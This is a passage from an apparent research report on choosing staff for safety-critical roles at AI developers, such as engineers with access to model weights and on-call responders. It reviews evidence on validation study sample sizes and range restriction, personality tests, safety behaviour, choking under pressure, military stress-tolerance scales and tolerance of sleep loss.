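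Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute each part of this argument. They think an employer's hiring method could plausibly correlate with the test at as much as .90. They cite studies in which employers commonly hire 30 percent of applicants or fewer, which narrows the range of scores further. They also argue that the statistical method behind the 2022 estimates understates the effect of range restriction.

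Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) reply in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they favour correcting whenever the necessary information exists. They accept that severe narrowing can occur, but think it is too uncommon to have affected most of the studies in past reviews. Many of those studies have no record of how the employer hired its staff, so neither side can settle the question by checking them.

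Some evidence favours Sackett and colleagues. The best-known estimate for cognitive ability rested on hundreds of older studies by the US Employment Service and on the assumption that scores varied about 50 percent more among applicants than among staff. Sackett and colleagues analysed newer data on about 38,000 people tested under the same procedures and put the difference at only 6 percent. Other researchers' reanalysis of the older studies implies about 16 percent. In the 2025 comparison of consumers, correcting the concurrent samples for range restriction would probably have overstated the test's validity among applicants.

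A 1984 review supports this. The average correlation was .34 in concurrent studies, .30 in predictive studies where the employer had not used the test to hire, and .26 in predictive studies where the employer had. It is unclear how far this applies to personality tests, because Sackett and colleagues say the figures are for cognitive ability tests, while Watrin and colleagues say they are for personality scales.

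The critics' point is important for an employer that has already been using a test. Suppose the test is one of three equally weighted methods that correlate with each other at .25, so that it correlates with applicants' total scores at .71. If the employer hires the top 30 percent on that total, the recruits' test scores will vary about a fifth less than the applicants' scores. The employer has its own applicants' scores on file, so it can calculate *U* and make the correction without borrowing a figure from elsewhere.

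For personality tests in general, the dispute changes very little. Employers have rarely selected strongly on personality, and the correlations are so low that multiplying them by 1.1 or 1.2 adds only a few hundredths. Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate for conscientiousness from .31 to .19, but they attribute the drop to newer data, not to range restriction. When they assumed as much range restriction as they thought plausible, the estimate rose only from .19 to .22. That increase raises an above-average scorer's chance of performing above average from 56 to 57 percent. The shortage of studies with real applicants is a much bigger reason for doubt.

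### How many people a study needs

A validation study can fail simply because it is too small. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. This means that if the test really does predict the outcome, the study has an 80 percent chance of finding a correlation strong enough that a worthless test would match it, in either direction, only one time in twenty. The number of people this requires is approximately

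*n* = (2.80 / *z*)² + 3

where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which is close to *r* itself when *r* is small. Halving the correlation therefore roughly quadruples the number of people.

| Correlation | People needed | Years to recruit them at 20 a year | Chance of detecting it with 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | 85 | 4 | 36% |
| .20 | 194 | 10 | 18% |
| .15 | 347 | 17 | 12% |

The number of people needed depends on the correlation the company will observe, before any correction. Watrin and colleagues found a correlation of .14 for conscientiousness in real applicants, and at that level a company would need about 400 people. It would need more if it had used the test to hire. In the earlier example, hiring only the top-scoring half reduced the observable correlation from .20 to .12, which would raise the number needed from 194 to about 540.

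Many published studies have been too small by this standard. The older US Employment Service studies averaged 75 people, and a study of that size would miss a correlation of .20 about three times in five. Small studies can also overstate a correlation. With 30 people, a correlation has to reach .36 to count as significant. If the true value is .20, every study of that size that reports a significant positive result will overstate it by at least 80 percent. A publisher that circulates only its successful small studies could therefore make a test look much better than it is without misreporting any results.

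An AI developer may have only 30 engineers with access to model weights. If it tested all of them and found a correlation of .20 between scores and safe conduct, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −.17 to .52. The test might predict safe conduct very well, or higher scorers might behave slightly less safely. Waiting ten years to recruit 194 engineers wouldn't solve the problem, because the job will have changed by then.

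Outcomes that happen only a few times a year are even harder to check a test against. Suppose that 5 percent of staff commit a recorded security breach during the study, and that the test correlates at .30 with the underlying tendency to do so. The company records only whether someone had a breach, and nearly everyone had none. This reduces the observable correlation to about .14, assuming that the tendency follows a bell curve and that a breach occurs once it passes a threshold. To detect a correlation that small, the company would need about 390 people, of whom about 19 would have a breach. At four breaches a year, each by a different person, that would take about five years. If only 1 percent of staff had a breach, the company would need about 1,200 people. A company where nobody has stolen model weights can't calculate a correlation between test scores and theft.

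A small employer can improve its chances of detecting a correlation by measuring something more common than a serious breach, such as departures from the approved transfer route. Several companies could also pool their results if they used the same test and defined the outcome the same way. Pooling different roles is riskier, because a trait that helps in one may hinder in another, and the combined study could show no correlation even though the trait matters in both.

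Otherwise the employer has to rely on research from elsewhere. Sackett and colleagues recommend using published averages as a guide to which methods are likely to work, not as estimates for a particular workplace, because results vary considerably between employers. Structured interviews had the highest average correlation of the methods they reviewed, at .42, but Sackett and colleagues estimate that the correlation would be below .18 in one in ten settings.

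### Professional standards and questions for a publisher

Two documents set the professional standards for this work in the United States. The *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, published by the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), deals specifically with hiring. Its current fifth edition became official policy of the American Psychological Association (APA) in August 2018. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the APA, the American Educational Research Association (AERA), and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), covers tests of all kinds.

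The current edition of the joint Standards dates from 2014 and covers workplace tests more fully than the previous edition. It is free to read, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) named the people who would write a new edition, and in 2026 AERA and NCME were still inviting comments from members, including on the chapter about workplace testing. A contract with a test publisher should therefore name the edition the publisher followed.

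Most employers will buy a test rather than develop one, so their main task is to judge the publisher's evidence. The technical manual is a better source than the brochure. SHL, a test publisher, states that most of its validation studies are concurrent, that it has typically not corrected them for range restriction, and that its manuals contain the information needed to evaluate its calculations. This is useful information about corrections, but a buyer still doesn't know how the tests perform with applicants who want the job. The following questions cover the main points.

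- Did you test applicants who believed that the score would count, or people who already had the job? Did the employer use the score to hire them?
- What outcome did you measure, and did the people who recorded it know the scores? If the outcome was a supervisor's overall rating, what evidence do you have about safety violations or leaks?
- How many people were in each study, and what was the correlation before any correction?
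- Which corrections did you make, and where did the figures for rating agreement and for *U* come from?
- Did you choose or weight the items using the same people whose results you are quoting? What happened when you tried the finished test on a new group?
- How many studies have you run in total, including those that found nothing, and may an outside researcher see the data?
- How much did the results differ between employers, and which of those employers had jobs like ours?
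- What does the test add to a structured interview and a background check?

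## Personality inventories as predictors of steady work and safe conduct

Conscientiousness predicts job performance better than any other Big Five trait, but several common hiring methods predict it much better. The table shows average correlations with overall job performance from the 2022 review by Sackett and colleagues. The last column covers inventories that ask people how they behave at work rather than in general.

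| Predictor | Average correlation | With questions about work |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .19 | .25 |
| Emotional stability | .09 | .23 |
| Agreeableness | .10 | .19 |
| Extraversion | .10 | .21 |
| Openness | .05 | .12 |
| Structured interview | .42 | |
| Job knowledge test | .40 | |
| Work sample | .33 | |
| Cognitive ability test | .31 | |

Someone who scores above average on openness has a 52 percent chance of being an above-average performer, barely more than the 50 percent expected if the test predicted nothing. The chance is 58 percent for someone who scores above average on conscientiousness when the questions are about work.

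The .19 validity estimate for conscientiousness is the average of results from four bodies of research, which range from .14 to .27. Differences between inventories may explain part of this range. In one of the reviews that Sackett and colleagues used, inventories built around the Big Five had a validity of .22, compared with .14 for those built on other models. A buyer should therefore ask the publisher which model the inventory is built on.

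Even .19 may be too high, because studies that find weak correlations are less likely to be published. In *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, Kepes and McDaniel (2015) reanalysed the largest collection of data on conscientiousness and estimated that missing studies had inflated the correlation by about 30 percent, or .06. If the 2022 figure has the same bias, the true value is between .13 and .15.

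The three methods with the highest correlations in the table are all specific to the job. Sackett and colleagues suggest that they predict well because they measure something close to the work itself. A work sample for an engineer might be reviewing a code change that contains a hidden fault. Work samples and knowledge tests suit only candidates who are already trained, as the people an AI developer hires for critical roles usually are.

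Candidates know they are being watched during a work sample, so it measures their maximum performance, whereas the questions in an inventory are about typical behaviour. The work sample's validity of .33 for overall job performance already reflects this disadvantage. The disadvantage may matter more for safe conduct, because most engineers can follow an approved transfer procedure and the company needs to know whether they will still follow it late at night six months later.

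### Questions about behaviour at work

An employer can add a work context by putting "at work" in each item or by telling applicants to answer based on how they behave in their jobs. In *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007), Robert Dipboye, a former journal editor, gives a likely reason this helps. When he gave his students the main inventories, many were unsure which situation an item referred to and what words such as "often" meant. Someone asked whether they are always prepared may think of meetings, holidays or both, so two equally careful engineers can get different scores by picturing different situations.

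People also behave differently in different places. Suppose that applicants give equal weight to their behaviour at home and at work when they answer, and that the two correlate at .50. A test that would correlate with performance at .25 if they considered only their behaviour at work would correlate at about .22.

This can't fully explain why the figure for emotional stability rises from .09 to .23. Even if behaviour at home had nothing to do with behaviour at work, giving the two equal weight would lower .23 only to .16. The two columns come from different sets of studies, which probably differ in other ways, such as the jobs and inventories they cover. The higher figures all come from a single 2012 review. A fairer comparison would give both versions of a test to the same applicants.

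Asking about behavior at work, rather than behavior in general, costs almost nothing and may make a personality test's results more dependable. Sackett and colleagues ranked hiring methods by the correlation with job performance that each would exceed in nine out of ten settings. Conscientiousness tests with work-specific questions came second, ahead of structured interviews, which have a higher average correlation but vary much more. This ranking is useful to employers too small to run their own studies, because they can't find out whether a method predicts poorly in their own setting.

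Adding such a test to a structured interview would raise the correlation from .42 to .49 if scores on the two were unrelated, but only to .43 if they correlated at .37.

### Narrow traits and ratings by colleagues

Conscientiousness combines several narrower traits, including orderliness and dutifulness. An engineer with a messy desk may never skip a security check, so a company might expect a test of dutifulness alone to predict performance better. Studies disagree on whether narrow traits add anything. A review by Dudley and colleagues, cited in *Testing Relations of Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence and the Incremental Predictive Validity*, found that they explained between 1 and 24 percent more of the variation in performance than the broad trait did, depending on the job. But in *Moderator effects of job complexity on the validity of forced-choice personality inventories*, Salgado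 (2017) cites research of his own in which narrow traits no longer predicted performance once the researchers had removed what those traits shared with the broad one. If that is right, a dutifulness scale predicts performance because it measures conscientiousness.

A narrow trait probably predicts best when the outcome is narrow too. Supervisors' overall ratings combine many kinds of behaviour, so a broad measure is likely to predict them better. If the company wants to predict departures from one procedure, dutifulness may be a better predictor than tidiness or ambition. The company should use its job analysis to choose the narrow scale before seeing any results, to avoid picking one that fits by chance.

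Another option is to ask people who know the candidate to rate their personality. A 2010 review by Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones found that other people's ratings of someone's personality predicted job performance considerably better than the person's own ratings did, and added information that the self-ratings lacked. One plausible reason is that colleagues have seen how the person behaves at work. They also have less reason than the candidate to give a flattering picture, at least when the ratings are confidential.

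Reviewers long quoted a correlation of .49 between peer ratings and job performance, higher than that of any method in the table, but this figure is unreliable. Sackett and colleagues checked the source and found that supervisors had often rated a particular trait, such as industriousness, rather than performance. The correlation therefore partly reflects agreement between peers and supervisors about someone's character.

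Personality ratings by colleagues suit internal moves better than outside hiring, where candidates choose their own referees and former employers may fear a lawsuit. A developer deciding whether to give an engineer access to model weights could ask several close colleagues to rate the engineer on a short conscientiousness scale. To check later whether the ratings predicted anything, the developer would need to measure the outcome with system logs or different raters. Otherwise a colleague's general liking for the engineer would raise both scores.

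### The dispute over whether to use the tests at all

Psychologists have argued about these correlations since at least 1965, when a review of 12 years of research concluded that nobody could recommend personality tests for most hiring decisions with a clear conscience. That view lasted until 1991, when two large reviews persuaded many researchers that the tests were useful. In 2007, Morgeson and colleagues, five former editors of the field's leading journals and a co-author, argued that the evidence had hardly changed between 1965 and 1991. According to one of them, Neal Schmitt, the average correlation in the 1965 review was .09, and the highest for any Big Five trait in 1991 was .13. The 1991 results looked better because the reviewers had corrected their figures upwards.

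The editors met to discuss whether applicants fake their answers, but several decided that low validity was the bigger problem. Across 12 reviews of personality tests, the median correlation with job performance was .10 before correction and .18 after. For cognitive tests, the medians were .20 and .40. Most of the editors doubted that employers should use published self-report inventories for hiring, and recommended research into other ways of measuring personality.

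In one reply, Ones and three colleagues argued that employers should judge the Big Five traits together, and pointed to other outcomes the traits predict, such as who emerges as a leader. In the other, Robert Tett and Neil Christiansen argued that averages understate how useful a well-chosen test can be. If agreeableness correlates with performance at .20 in half of all jobs and at −.20 in the other half, the average is zero, but the test is useful in every job if the employer knows whether the correlation there is positive or negative.

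In their rejoinder, *Are We Getting Fooled Again?* (2007), Morgeson and colleagues used the first group's numbers. After corrections, the five traits added together correlated with overall performance at .23, no better than conscientiousness alone. With the best possible weights, all five explained about 7 percent of the variation in performance. The gain from combining traits may be even smaller in real hiring. In one comparison, the traits were almost unrelated to one another among students but correlated at .34 on average among applicants, whose answers tended to describe an ideal employee.

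Morgeson and colleagues found the argument about averages more interesting, but insisted that researchers must predict the direction of a relation before looking at the data. In studies of 75 people, a worthless test will by chance produce correlations that average about .09 in size if researchers ignore whether they are positive or negative. Researchers who explain the direction of each correlation only after seeing it can therefore make such a test look as good as agreeableness does in the table.

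Part of the disagreement is about which correction is fair. Many of the reviews corrected for random error in the personality test to estimate how well a perfect measure of the trait would predict performance. Morgeson and colleagues are right that this is irrelevant to an employer, who has only the imperfect scores. Correcting for noise in supervisors' ratings is easier to defend, because the employer benefits from good work even when a supervisor fails to notice it. The table's estimates for general inventories include only this second correction, which raises the average for conscientiousness from about .15 to .19.

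The newer estimates support the critics on the size of the correlations. The critics' complaint that the traits leave over 90 percent of the variation unexplained is weaker, because it relies on squaring the correlations.

Later work also gives some support to Tett and Christiansen. *Occupational characteristics moderate personality–performance relations in major occupational groups* (2021), by Michael Wilmot and Ones, combined reviews covering 539 studies and 89,639 workers. According to the University of Arkansas' *Personality Traits Predict Performance Differently Across Different Jobs* (2021), agreeableness predicted performance better in healthcare, and extraversion did so in sales and management. The researchers also compared these results with experts' ratings of the traits each kind of work requires. In 77 percent of the occupational groups, the two traits rated highest were also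 the two that predicted performance best. Experts can therefore often pick the right traits in advance, at least for familiar jobs such as nursing, but they have much less information about what is needed to test AI models for dangerous abilities.

### Why conscientiousness predicts less in complex jobs

Conscientiousness seems to matter less in the kind of work AI researchers do. Wilmot and Ones (2019) drew on 92 earlier reviews in *A century of research on conscientiousness at work*. They compared eight occupations and found the trait predicted performance less well in highly complex ones. In their 2021 paper, they found the same pattern across nine groups, although conscientiousness still predicted performance to some extent in all of them.

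Salgado gives figures for forced-choice inventories, in which applicants choose between statements that sound about equally flattering. For the type of inventory that worked best, conscientiousness correlated with performance at .43 in simple jobs, .36 in moderately complex jobs and .22 in highly complex ones. Engineers, lawyers and pilots were in the highly complex group, and police officers were in the moderately complex one. These figures are much more heavily corrected than those in the table, so the two sets are not comparable. Before correction, they were .22, .22 and .13. The difference between simple and moderately complex jobs therefore comes entirely from the corrections, but the drop for highly complex jobs also appears in the uncorrected figures. The estimate for highly complex jobs has a wide margin of error because it comes from only six samples with 1,113 people.

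Salgado defines a complex job as one with unclear goals, tasks that seldom repeat and few standard procedures. Planning and persistence still help in such jobs, but they help less when someone must first work out what the problem is. Salgado also cites researchers who suspect that conscientiousness can hinder performance in jobs that depend on creativity.

Ability may be part of the explanation. *The Interaction Between Conscientiousness and General Mental Ability* reports that in three of four samples, conscientiousness made up for low or moderate ability. Among people of high ability, being very conscientious made no difference to task performance or even worsened it. AI developers choose researchers largely for their ability, so many of their staff may be in the group for whom conscientiousness matters least.

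*Too Much of a Good Thing* (2012) reports that, in two samples, the benefits of conscientiousness and emotional stability levelled off above a certain score, which was higher in complex jobs than in simple ones. In a complex job, each extra point on the test may therefore help less, but continue to help up to a higher score. If the benefits do level off, an employer has more reason to set a minimum score than to prefer the highest scorer, though the minimum that suits a warehouse would be too low for a research team.

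Salgado's results are weak grounds for a research company to test for openness. With one type of forced-choice inventory, openness correlated with performance at .34 in highly complex jobs, but that figure comes from five samples with 1,066 people. The correlations for the other two types were .08 and .10, with about 6,400 people between them.

All these studies measure how well people do their whole job. Moving model weights by the approved route is a routine task within a complex job, with a clear goal and a standard procedure, so the reasons conscientiousness matters less in research don't obviously apply to it. Conscientiousness might therefore help predict who will follow the transfer procedure even if it does little to predict who will make discoveries. A company would have to check this against its own records or those of similar employers.

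### Accidents and the behaviour that causes them

Research on accidents is more relevant to safety-critical employers. Clarke and Robertson (2005) combined studies of accidents at work and elsewhere, including on the road. After corrections, accidents correlated at .27 with low conscientiousness and .26 with low agreeableness. These correlations are higher than those for job performance in the table, although differences in the corrections may explain some of the gap.

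If conscientiousness correlates at −.27 with the underlying tendency to have an accident, people with ordinary scores would still have most of the accidents. Suppose that 5 percent of a workforce has an accident in a given year. Among the least conscientious tenth of staff, about 11 percent would have one, which is more than double the average risk. Most of this group would still have no accident, and people outside it would have more than three-quarters of all the accidents. A real test would predict accidents somewhat less well if the −.27 includes a correction for measurement error in the test.

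Accidents also depend on luck and on how dangerous the job is, so a careless electrician may go years without a shock. *A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety* (Beus, Dhanani and McCord, 2015) therefore examined unsafe behaviour as well as accidents. It covered 69 studies, according to *Personality and safety citizenship* (Laurent, Chmiel and Hansez, 2020). People who were more agreeable or more conscientious behaved more safely, while those who were more extraverted or more neurotic behaved less safely. Openness made no difference. Agreeableness, which predicts overall performance poorly, explained more of the differences in safety behaviour than any other trait.

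Beus and colleagues also found that the narrow traits of sensation-seeking, anger, impulsiveness and altruism were all related to safety behaviour. Only sensation-seeking had a stronger relation than its broad trait, extraversion. An employer worried about safety therefore has a clear reason to use a narrow scale for sensation-seeking, but otherwise loses little by using broad scales.

The review then tested whether personality affects accidents by changing how safely people behave, and the data fitted this model. If personality affects accidents only through behaviour, a trait's correlation with accidents equals its correlation with behaviour multiplied by the correlation between behaviour and accidents. If both of those were .30, for example, the trait would correlate with accidents at only .09.

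This makes the accident figures look suspiciously high. For a trait to correlate with accidents at .27 through behaviour alone, the correlations between trait and behaviour and between behaviour and accidents would each have to be about .52, far above what personality research usually finds. Either personality also affects accidents in some other way, perhaps through the jobs and roads people choose, or .27 is too high.

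Employers have reason to record unsafe behaviour because it is more common than accidents. A personality test also has a better chance of predicting it, since traits affect accidents through behaviour. An AI developer could count unapproved copies, or approvals that someone gave without reading the request.

### Safety climate

A review by Beus and colleagues compared how well personality and safety climate explain safety behaviour. Safety climate is how staff perceive the importance of safety at their workplace. One sign of a poor climate is a manager who praises an engineer for finishing early without asking how they did it. Climate accounted for most of the explained differences in safety behaviour, but agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism explained a substantial part that climate did not.

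The finding is easy to exaggerate, because a factor can account for most of the explained variation but only a small share of the total. If climate and personality together explained 20 percent of the differences between people, climate could account for 12 percent, personality for 8 percent, and other factors for the remaining 80 percent.

Climate may also look more important than it is when the same people report on both their workplace and their own behaviour. Someone who takes shortcuts has a motive to say that the managers don't care, and a cheerful employee may rate both the company and themselves highly. A developer could reduce this problem by averaging a whole team's climate ratings and measuring behaviour from access logs.

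The comparison between climate and personality also depends on the sample. A study that covers both well-run and badly run workplaces will find large differences in climate. Within a single company, where everyone works under the same managers and rules, climate varies less, and personality may explain a larger share of the remaining variation. Screening may therefore still be useful for a company with a good climate.

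A better test affects only new recruits, a few at a time, while a change in what managers reward affects everyone at once, which matters when a company decides where to spend its effort. Suppose the approved method of transfer takes all night and a manager complains about every delay. Conscientious engineers will probably keep using it longer than others, but a faster approved method would make all of them much less tempted to break the rules.

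### From factories and roads to desk work

Most of this evidence comes from work in which people can get physically hurt, so it may not apply as well to AI developers. An engineer who leaves a copy of a model's weights on a laptop is in no physical danger and may never learn that anyone took it, whereas a factory worker who ignores a guard rail may be injured within seconds. The results differ even between types of accident, since Clarke and Robertson found that extraversion predicted accidents on the road but not at work.

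The safest way to judge whether a result applies to another job is to ask why the trait predicts safety. Conscientiousness seems the most likely trait to carry over, because planning, checking and finishing work should help in an office as much as in a factory. Sensation-seeking is less promising, because mistakes such as copying a file to the wrong server don't offer the excitement of driving fast. However, someone who enjoys getting past barriers might be tempted to bypass security controls.

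Agreeableness is the hardest trait to judge. According to Laurent and colleagues, Beus and colleagues attribute its effect to agreeable people wanting good relations with others, which unsafe behaviour would endanger. On a building site, the person at risk is often a workmate nearby. When an engineer handles model weights, the possible victims are strangers, while a colleague who wants the file now would be grateful for a shortcut. Agreeableness could then make the engineer less safe, so a company that copied a construction firm's requirement for high agreeableness might increase its risk.

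A study by Laurent and colleagues covered work somewhat closer to that of an AI developer. They surveyed 290 employees in departments that help prepare vaccines at a Belgian pharmaceutical company, of whom about 44 percent were white-collar workers and another 21 percent were managers. The survey measured voluntary effort for safety, such as helping colleagues to work safely or trying to improve procedures. More conscientious employees reported more of this effort, apparently because they cared more about safety and knew more about how to achieve it. Altruism, one part of agreeableness, was directly related to helping colleagues but not to efforts on behalf of the company.

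The result is encouraging for conscientiousness, but it is weak evidence for using the trait to choose between job applicants. Employees described their own personality, motivation, knowledge and behaviour in the same survey, so anyone who likes to appear responsible would score highly on all four. The employees surveyed already had their jobs, and only 42 percent of those invited took part, perhaps those who cared most about safety.

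The study's final measure also omits speaking up and reporting violations, the behaviour that matters most for someone who evaluates AI models, so an employee could score very highly without ever having told a manager something unwelcome. The researchers began with 27 questions, including some about this behaviour. They wanted to separate efforts that benefit individuals from efforts that benefit the company, and none of the questions about it fitted clearly into either group.

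## Assessing how people perform under pressure

Most personality research measures people over months of ordinary work. An on-call responder at an AI developer may spend months on maintenance and then have 20 minutes to stop an AI agent that is using stolen credentials. A good record in ordinary work may be a poor guide to how the responder will perform in that emergency.

Sosnowski and Brosnan (2023), in *Under pressure*, define pressure as a situation in which what happens to someone depends on how well they perform, and they treat it as a matter of degree. For a responder, pressure can come from an acute threat, such as a leak that nobody can reverse, from too little time to check each step, from a dozen managers watching on the call, or from fatigue when an incident lasts all night. Months of alarms and broken sleep also cause chronic strain, which Sosnowski and Brosnan distinguish from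 the acute stress of a single event. Someone who copes well with a deadline may cope badly with an audience or a lost night's sleep, so the job analysis should record which of these pressures the role involves.

### Typical and maximum performance

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli distinguished typical from maximum performance in 1988, when they found that supermarket cashiers' usual speed was a poor guide to their best speed. They attributed this to motivation. Klehe and Anderson's *Working Hard and Working Smart* describes the theory that people show their maximum when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best and have to keep it up only briefly. Nearly everyone then tries hard, so the remaining differences in performance come mainly from knowledge and skill. On an ordinary day, people choose whether to concentrate, how hard to work and when to ease off, so motivation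 matters too.

Klehe and Anderson tested this on 138 students who looked up prices on two retailers' websites for an hour and a half. Eight others left because they found the work too tiring or dull. Under maximum-performance conditions, the students put in more effort, and their results depended less on differences in effort and more on differences in knowledge and skill. The contrast isn't always large. In a later study of cashiers, mental ability predicted best speed only slightly better than it predicted usual speed.

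Supervisors' annual ratings mostly reflect typical performance, because they average performance over months when staff seldom think about being assessed. Structured interviews may have a similar limitation. Klehe and Anderson cite a study of business students in which interviews predicted typical teamwork better than maximum teamwork.

The first hour of a real emergency is probably a test of maximum performance, but by the fourteenth hour a tired responder has to choose to keep checking each step, and ordinary habits of care may matter again.

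### Who fails under pressure

Psychologists call it choking when someone performs below their ability in response to pressure. According to *Mental toughness and choking susceptibility in athletes*, some researchers count a poor performance as choking only if the person wanted to succeed, could have done better and thought the occasion was important.

Sosnowski and Brosnan review three explanations for why people perform worse under pressure. Worry may take up attention that the task needs. Pressure may also make people monitor their own movements, which disrupts skills they normally perform without thinking. Or the desire to succeed may agitate them so much that they respond too fast. Brain imaging gives some support to all three, and more than one may apply. For a responder, worry seems the most likely problem, because diagnosing a fault means keeping several facts in mind.

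Skilled people can also choke under pressure. In the studies that Sosnowski and Brosnan review, expert golfers who thought about the stakes were more likely to miss a putt than novices were. On hard mathematics problems, people with a large working memory (the capacity to hold and use information for a short time) were the most likely to choke. One suggested reason is that they normally rely on demanding methods that pressure makes unusable. Companies that hire mainly for ability may therefore select people who are prone to choking, although someone who starts from a very high level may still outperform everyone else after a large drop.

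Neuroticism, or low emotional stability, is the trait with the clearest laboratory evidence. *Who Chokes Under Pressure?* (Byrne, Silasi-Mansat and Worthy, 2014) reports two experiments on all the Big Five traits. In the first, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Can Personality Traits Predict Who Chokes Under Pressure?*, 127 students repeatedly chose between two decks of cards, one that paid more at once and one that paid more in the long run. Each student in the high-pressure group believed that a partner had already reached the target and would lose a bonus if the student fell short. More neurotic students did worse under pressure, though no trait was related to performance without it. A second experiment with an added deadline gave the same result.

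If this holds outside the laboratory, the weak average correlation between emotional stability and job performance understates how useful the trait is for predicting behaviour in emergencies. But the students risked only a small sum of money. People also choose their jobs, a problem that *Risk, Time Pressure and Selection Effects* raises for all such experiments. If very anxious engineers avoid on-call work, the applicants for it will differ less in neuroticism than students do, so a test will be less useful for choosing between them.

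Studies of sport have found stronger relationships, but their samples are small. *Self-consciousness and trait anxiety as predictors of choking in sport* (2004) reports on 66 basketball players who took 20 free throws under low pressure and under high pressure. Two scales, one for attention to one's own thoughts and one for bodily signs of anxiety, together accounted for 35 percent of the variance in choking. That is equivalent to a correlation of about .59, which is suspiciously high for personality research. The two scales were also the best of several the researchers tried on the same players.

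In other studies, athletes report whether they have choked. Clarke, Sheffield and Akehurst (2020), in *Personality Predictors of Yips and Choking Susceptibility*, compared the traits of 155 golfers and archers with the athletes' own reports. About two-thirds said they had choked. Anxious people may remember their failures better, so these reports are weak evidence about who fails.

A study closer to the responder's job found that none of the Big Five traits predicted when trainee police commanders acted or whether they were right. Tejeiro, McIlroy and colleagues (2024), in *The top tier of the Big Five does not predict police decisions*, gave 156 trainees in Spain two written emergencies. At each of three stages, the trainees could act or wait for more information. In one emergency, a person was in danger in the sea, and nearly two-thirds of the trainees chose to jump in, which experts had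 judged the officer should never do. However, the personality test had only four questions per trait, and the trainees typed their answers into a phone in a lecture hall, with no lives at stake. Differences might have appeared if they had felt real fear.

### Stress-tolerance scales

Test publishers also sell questionnaires designed to measure how people cope with stress. Hardiness scales cover commitment, a sense of control and a readiness to see difficulty as a challenge. Grit scales cover perseverance and lasting interest in long-term goals. On resilience scales, people rate how quickly they recover from setbacks. Mental toughness scales cover similar qualities.

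The military has tested these scales more than most employers have, usually by giving them to candidates at the start of a gruelling selection course and recording who finishes. *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings* (Jones, Smith and colleagues, 2022) covers 34 studies, including these six.

| People followed | Number | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US special forces candidates | 1,138 | Hardiness | Higher scorers were more likely to graduate |
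| Royal Marines recruits, UK | 484 | Resilience, self-confidence | Higher scorers were more likely to finish |
| Norwegian soldiers on a 250 km ski march | 178 | Hardiness | Predicted success after allowing for fitness |
| US Navy SEAL candidates | 146 | Belief that stress is helpful | Believers lasted longer, but did not finish significantly more often |
| Australian special forces candidates | 115 | Mental toughness, hardiness, self-efficacy | Only mental toughness predicted passing |
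| Australian special forces applicants | 95 | Hardiness | No difference between those who passed and failed |

The results for hardiness conflict less than they seem to, because a study of 95 people has only about an even chance of detecting a correlation of .20. The last row is therefore weak evidence that hardiness makes no difference. But the effect is clearly not large, and Jones and colleagues concluded that no single measure predicted performance consistently across tasks.

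*The grit effect* (Eskreis-Winkler, Shulman and colleagues, 2014) compares a stress-tolerance scale, which measures grit, with simpler measures of intelligence and physical fitness. The study followed 677 candidates through a 24-day selection course for US Army special operations, which 58 percent completed. If the average candidate had a 58 percent chance of finishing, the results imply a chance of about 64 percent for a candidate one standard deviation above average in grit, compared with 69 percent for the same advantage in intelligence and 71 percent in physical fitness. Grit did add some information to the other two measures, because it was almost unrelated to them.

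Dutch researchers Huijzer, de Jonge and colleagues reached a similar result with a much larger set of questionnaires in *Predicting special forces dropout via explainable machine learning* (2024). They gave 274 recruits physical tests and tests of resilience, mental toughness, coping, self-efficacy and the Big Five. They fitted a statistical model to part of the group and checked it on the rest to guard against chance patterns. Given one recruit who graduated and one who dropped out, the model could tell which was which about 70 percent of the time. The best single predictor was the time taken to run 2,800 metres. The most useful psychological score was the need for connection with other people, and recruits with a greater need were more likely to drop out.

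Results from other courses are less consistent. *Can Physiological and Psychological Factors Predict Dropout* reports that no psychological measure, including hardiness, predicted who left a ten-day winter survival course. *Continuous Measurement of Reconnaissance Marines in Training* reports that extraversion and positive mood were the traits most closely associated with finishing training among 115 US reconnaissance marines.

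*The keys to success* (da Silva, Mair and colleagues, 2026), a German study of special forces selection, reports far stronger relations but deserves little weight. It found correlations of about .7 between psychological measures and success in selection. The number of candidates is secret, and a correlation that large can be statistically significant with only about ten people. The final ranking also included the psychologists' own assessments, so the study partly correlated the measures with themselves. The researchers warn against treating the results as predictions.

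The bigger problem for an AI developer is that these studies mostly measure persistence. A candidate who marches for three weeks with a heavy pack has shown determination, which may matter to someone facing months on call, but has not shown that they can diagnose a fault quickly. The scales also overlap heavily with one another and with conscientiousness. Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues found a correlation of .64 between grit and conscientiousness among 442 sales staff, although grit better predicted who was still selling six months later. *Putting the Goal Back into Grit* cites reviews that found only a weak relation between grit and achievement overall.

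Much of the research on pilots concerns mental abilities. *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting*, a 2026 review of 93 studies, includes 31 that relate abilities such as attention to flight performance. Huijzer and colleagues cite a study of 12,924 military pilots in which some psychological measures were associated with graduation from training, though graduating is different from handling an emergency such as an engine failure. Jones and colleagues also searched for studies of space travel and expeditions, but every study that met their criteria covered military or police personnel. They dropped emergency crews after a trial search because the research was too varied.

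### Fatigue and months of strain

People differ greatly in how well they function without sleep, and the differences last. In *Healthy Adults Display Long-Term Trait-Like Neurobehavioral Resilience and Vulnerability to Sleep Loss*, Dennis, Wohl and colleagues (2017) kept 23 adults awake on separate occasions, on average more than a year apart. The same people tended to do badly each time, with stability of 82 to 95 percent depending on the measure. But how people felt did not match how well they performed, so an employer learns little by asking applicants whether they cope well with sleepless nights.

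It is unclear whether personality tests can predict who will cope with sleep loss. *Sleep loss suicidal ideation* cites two laboratory studies in which sleep loss reduced extraverts' alertness more than introverts'. Among the reconnaissance marines, however, extraversion was associated with success. *Classifying attentional vulnerability to total sleep deprivation using baseline features* notes that there is no simple way to estimate how sleep loss will affect a particular person. Employers can protect vulnerable staff without identifying them by limiting the length of shifts.

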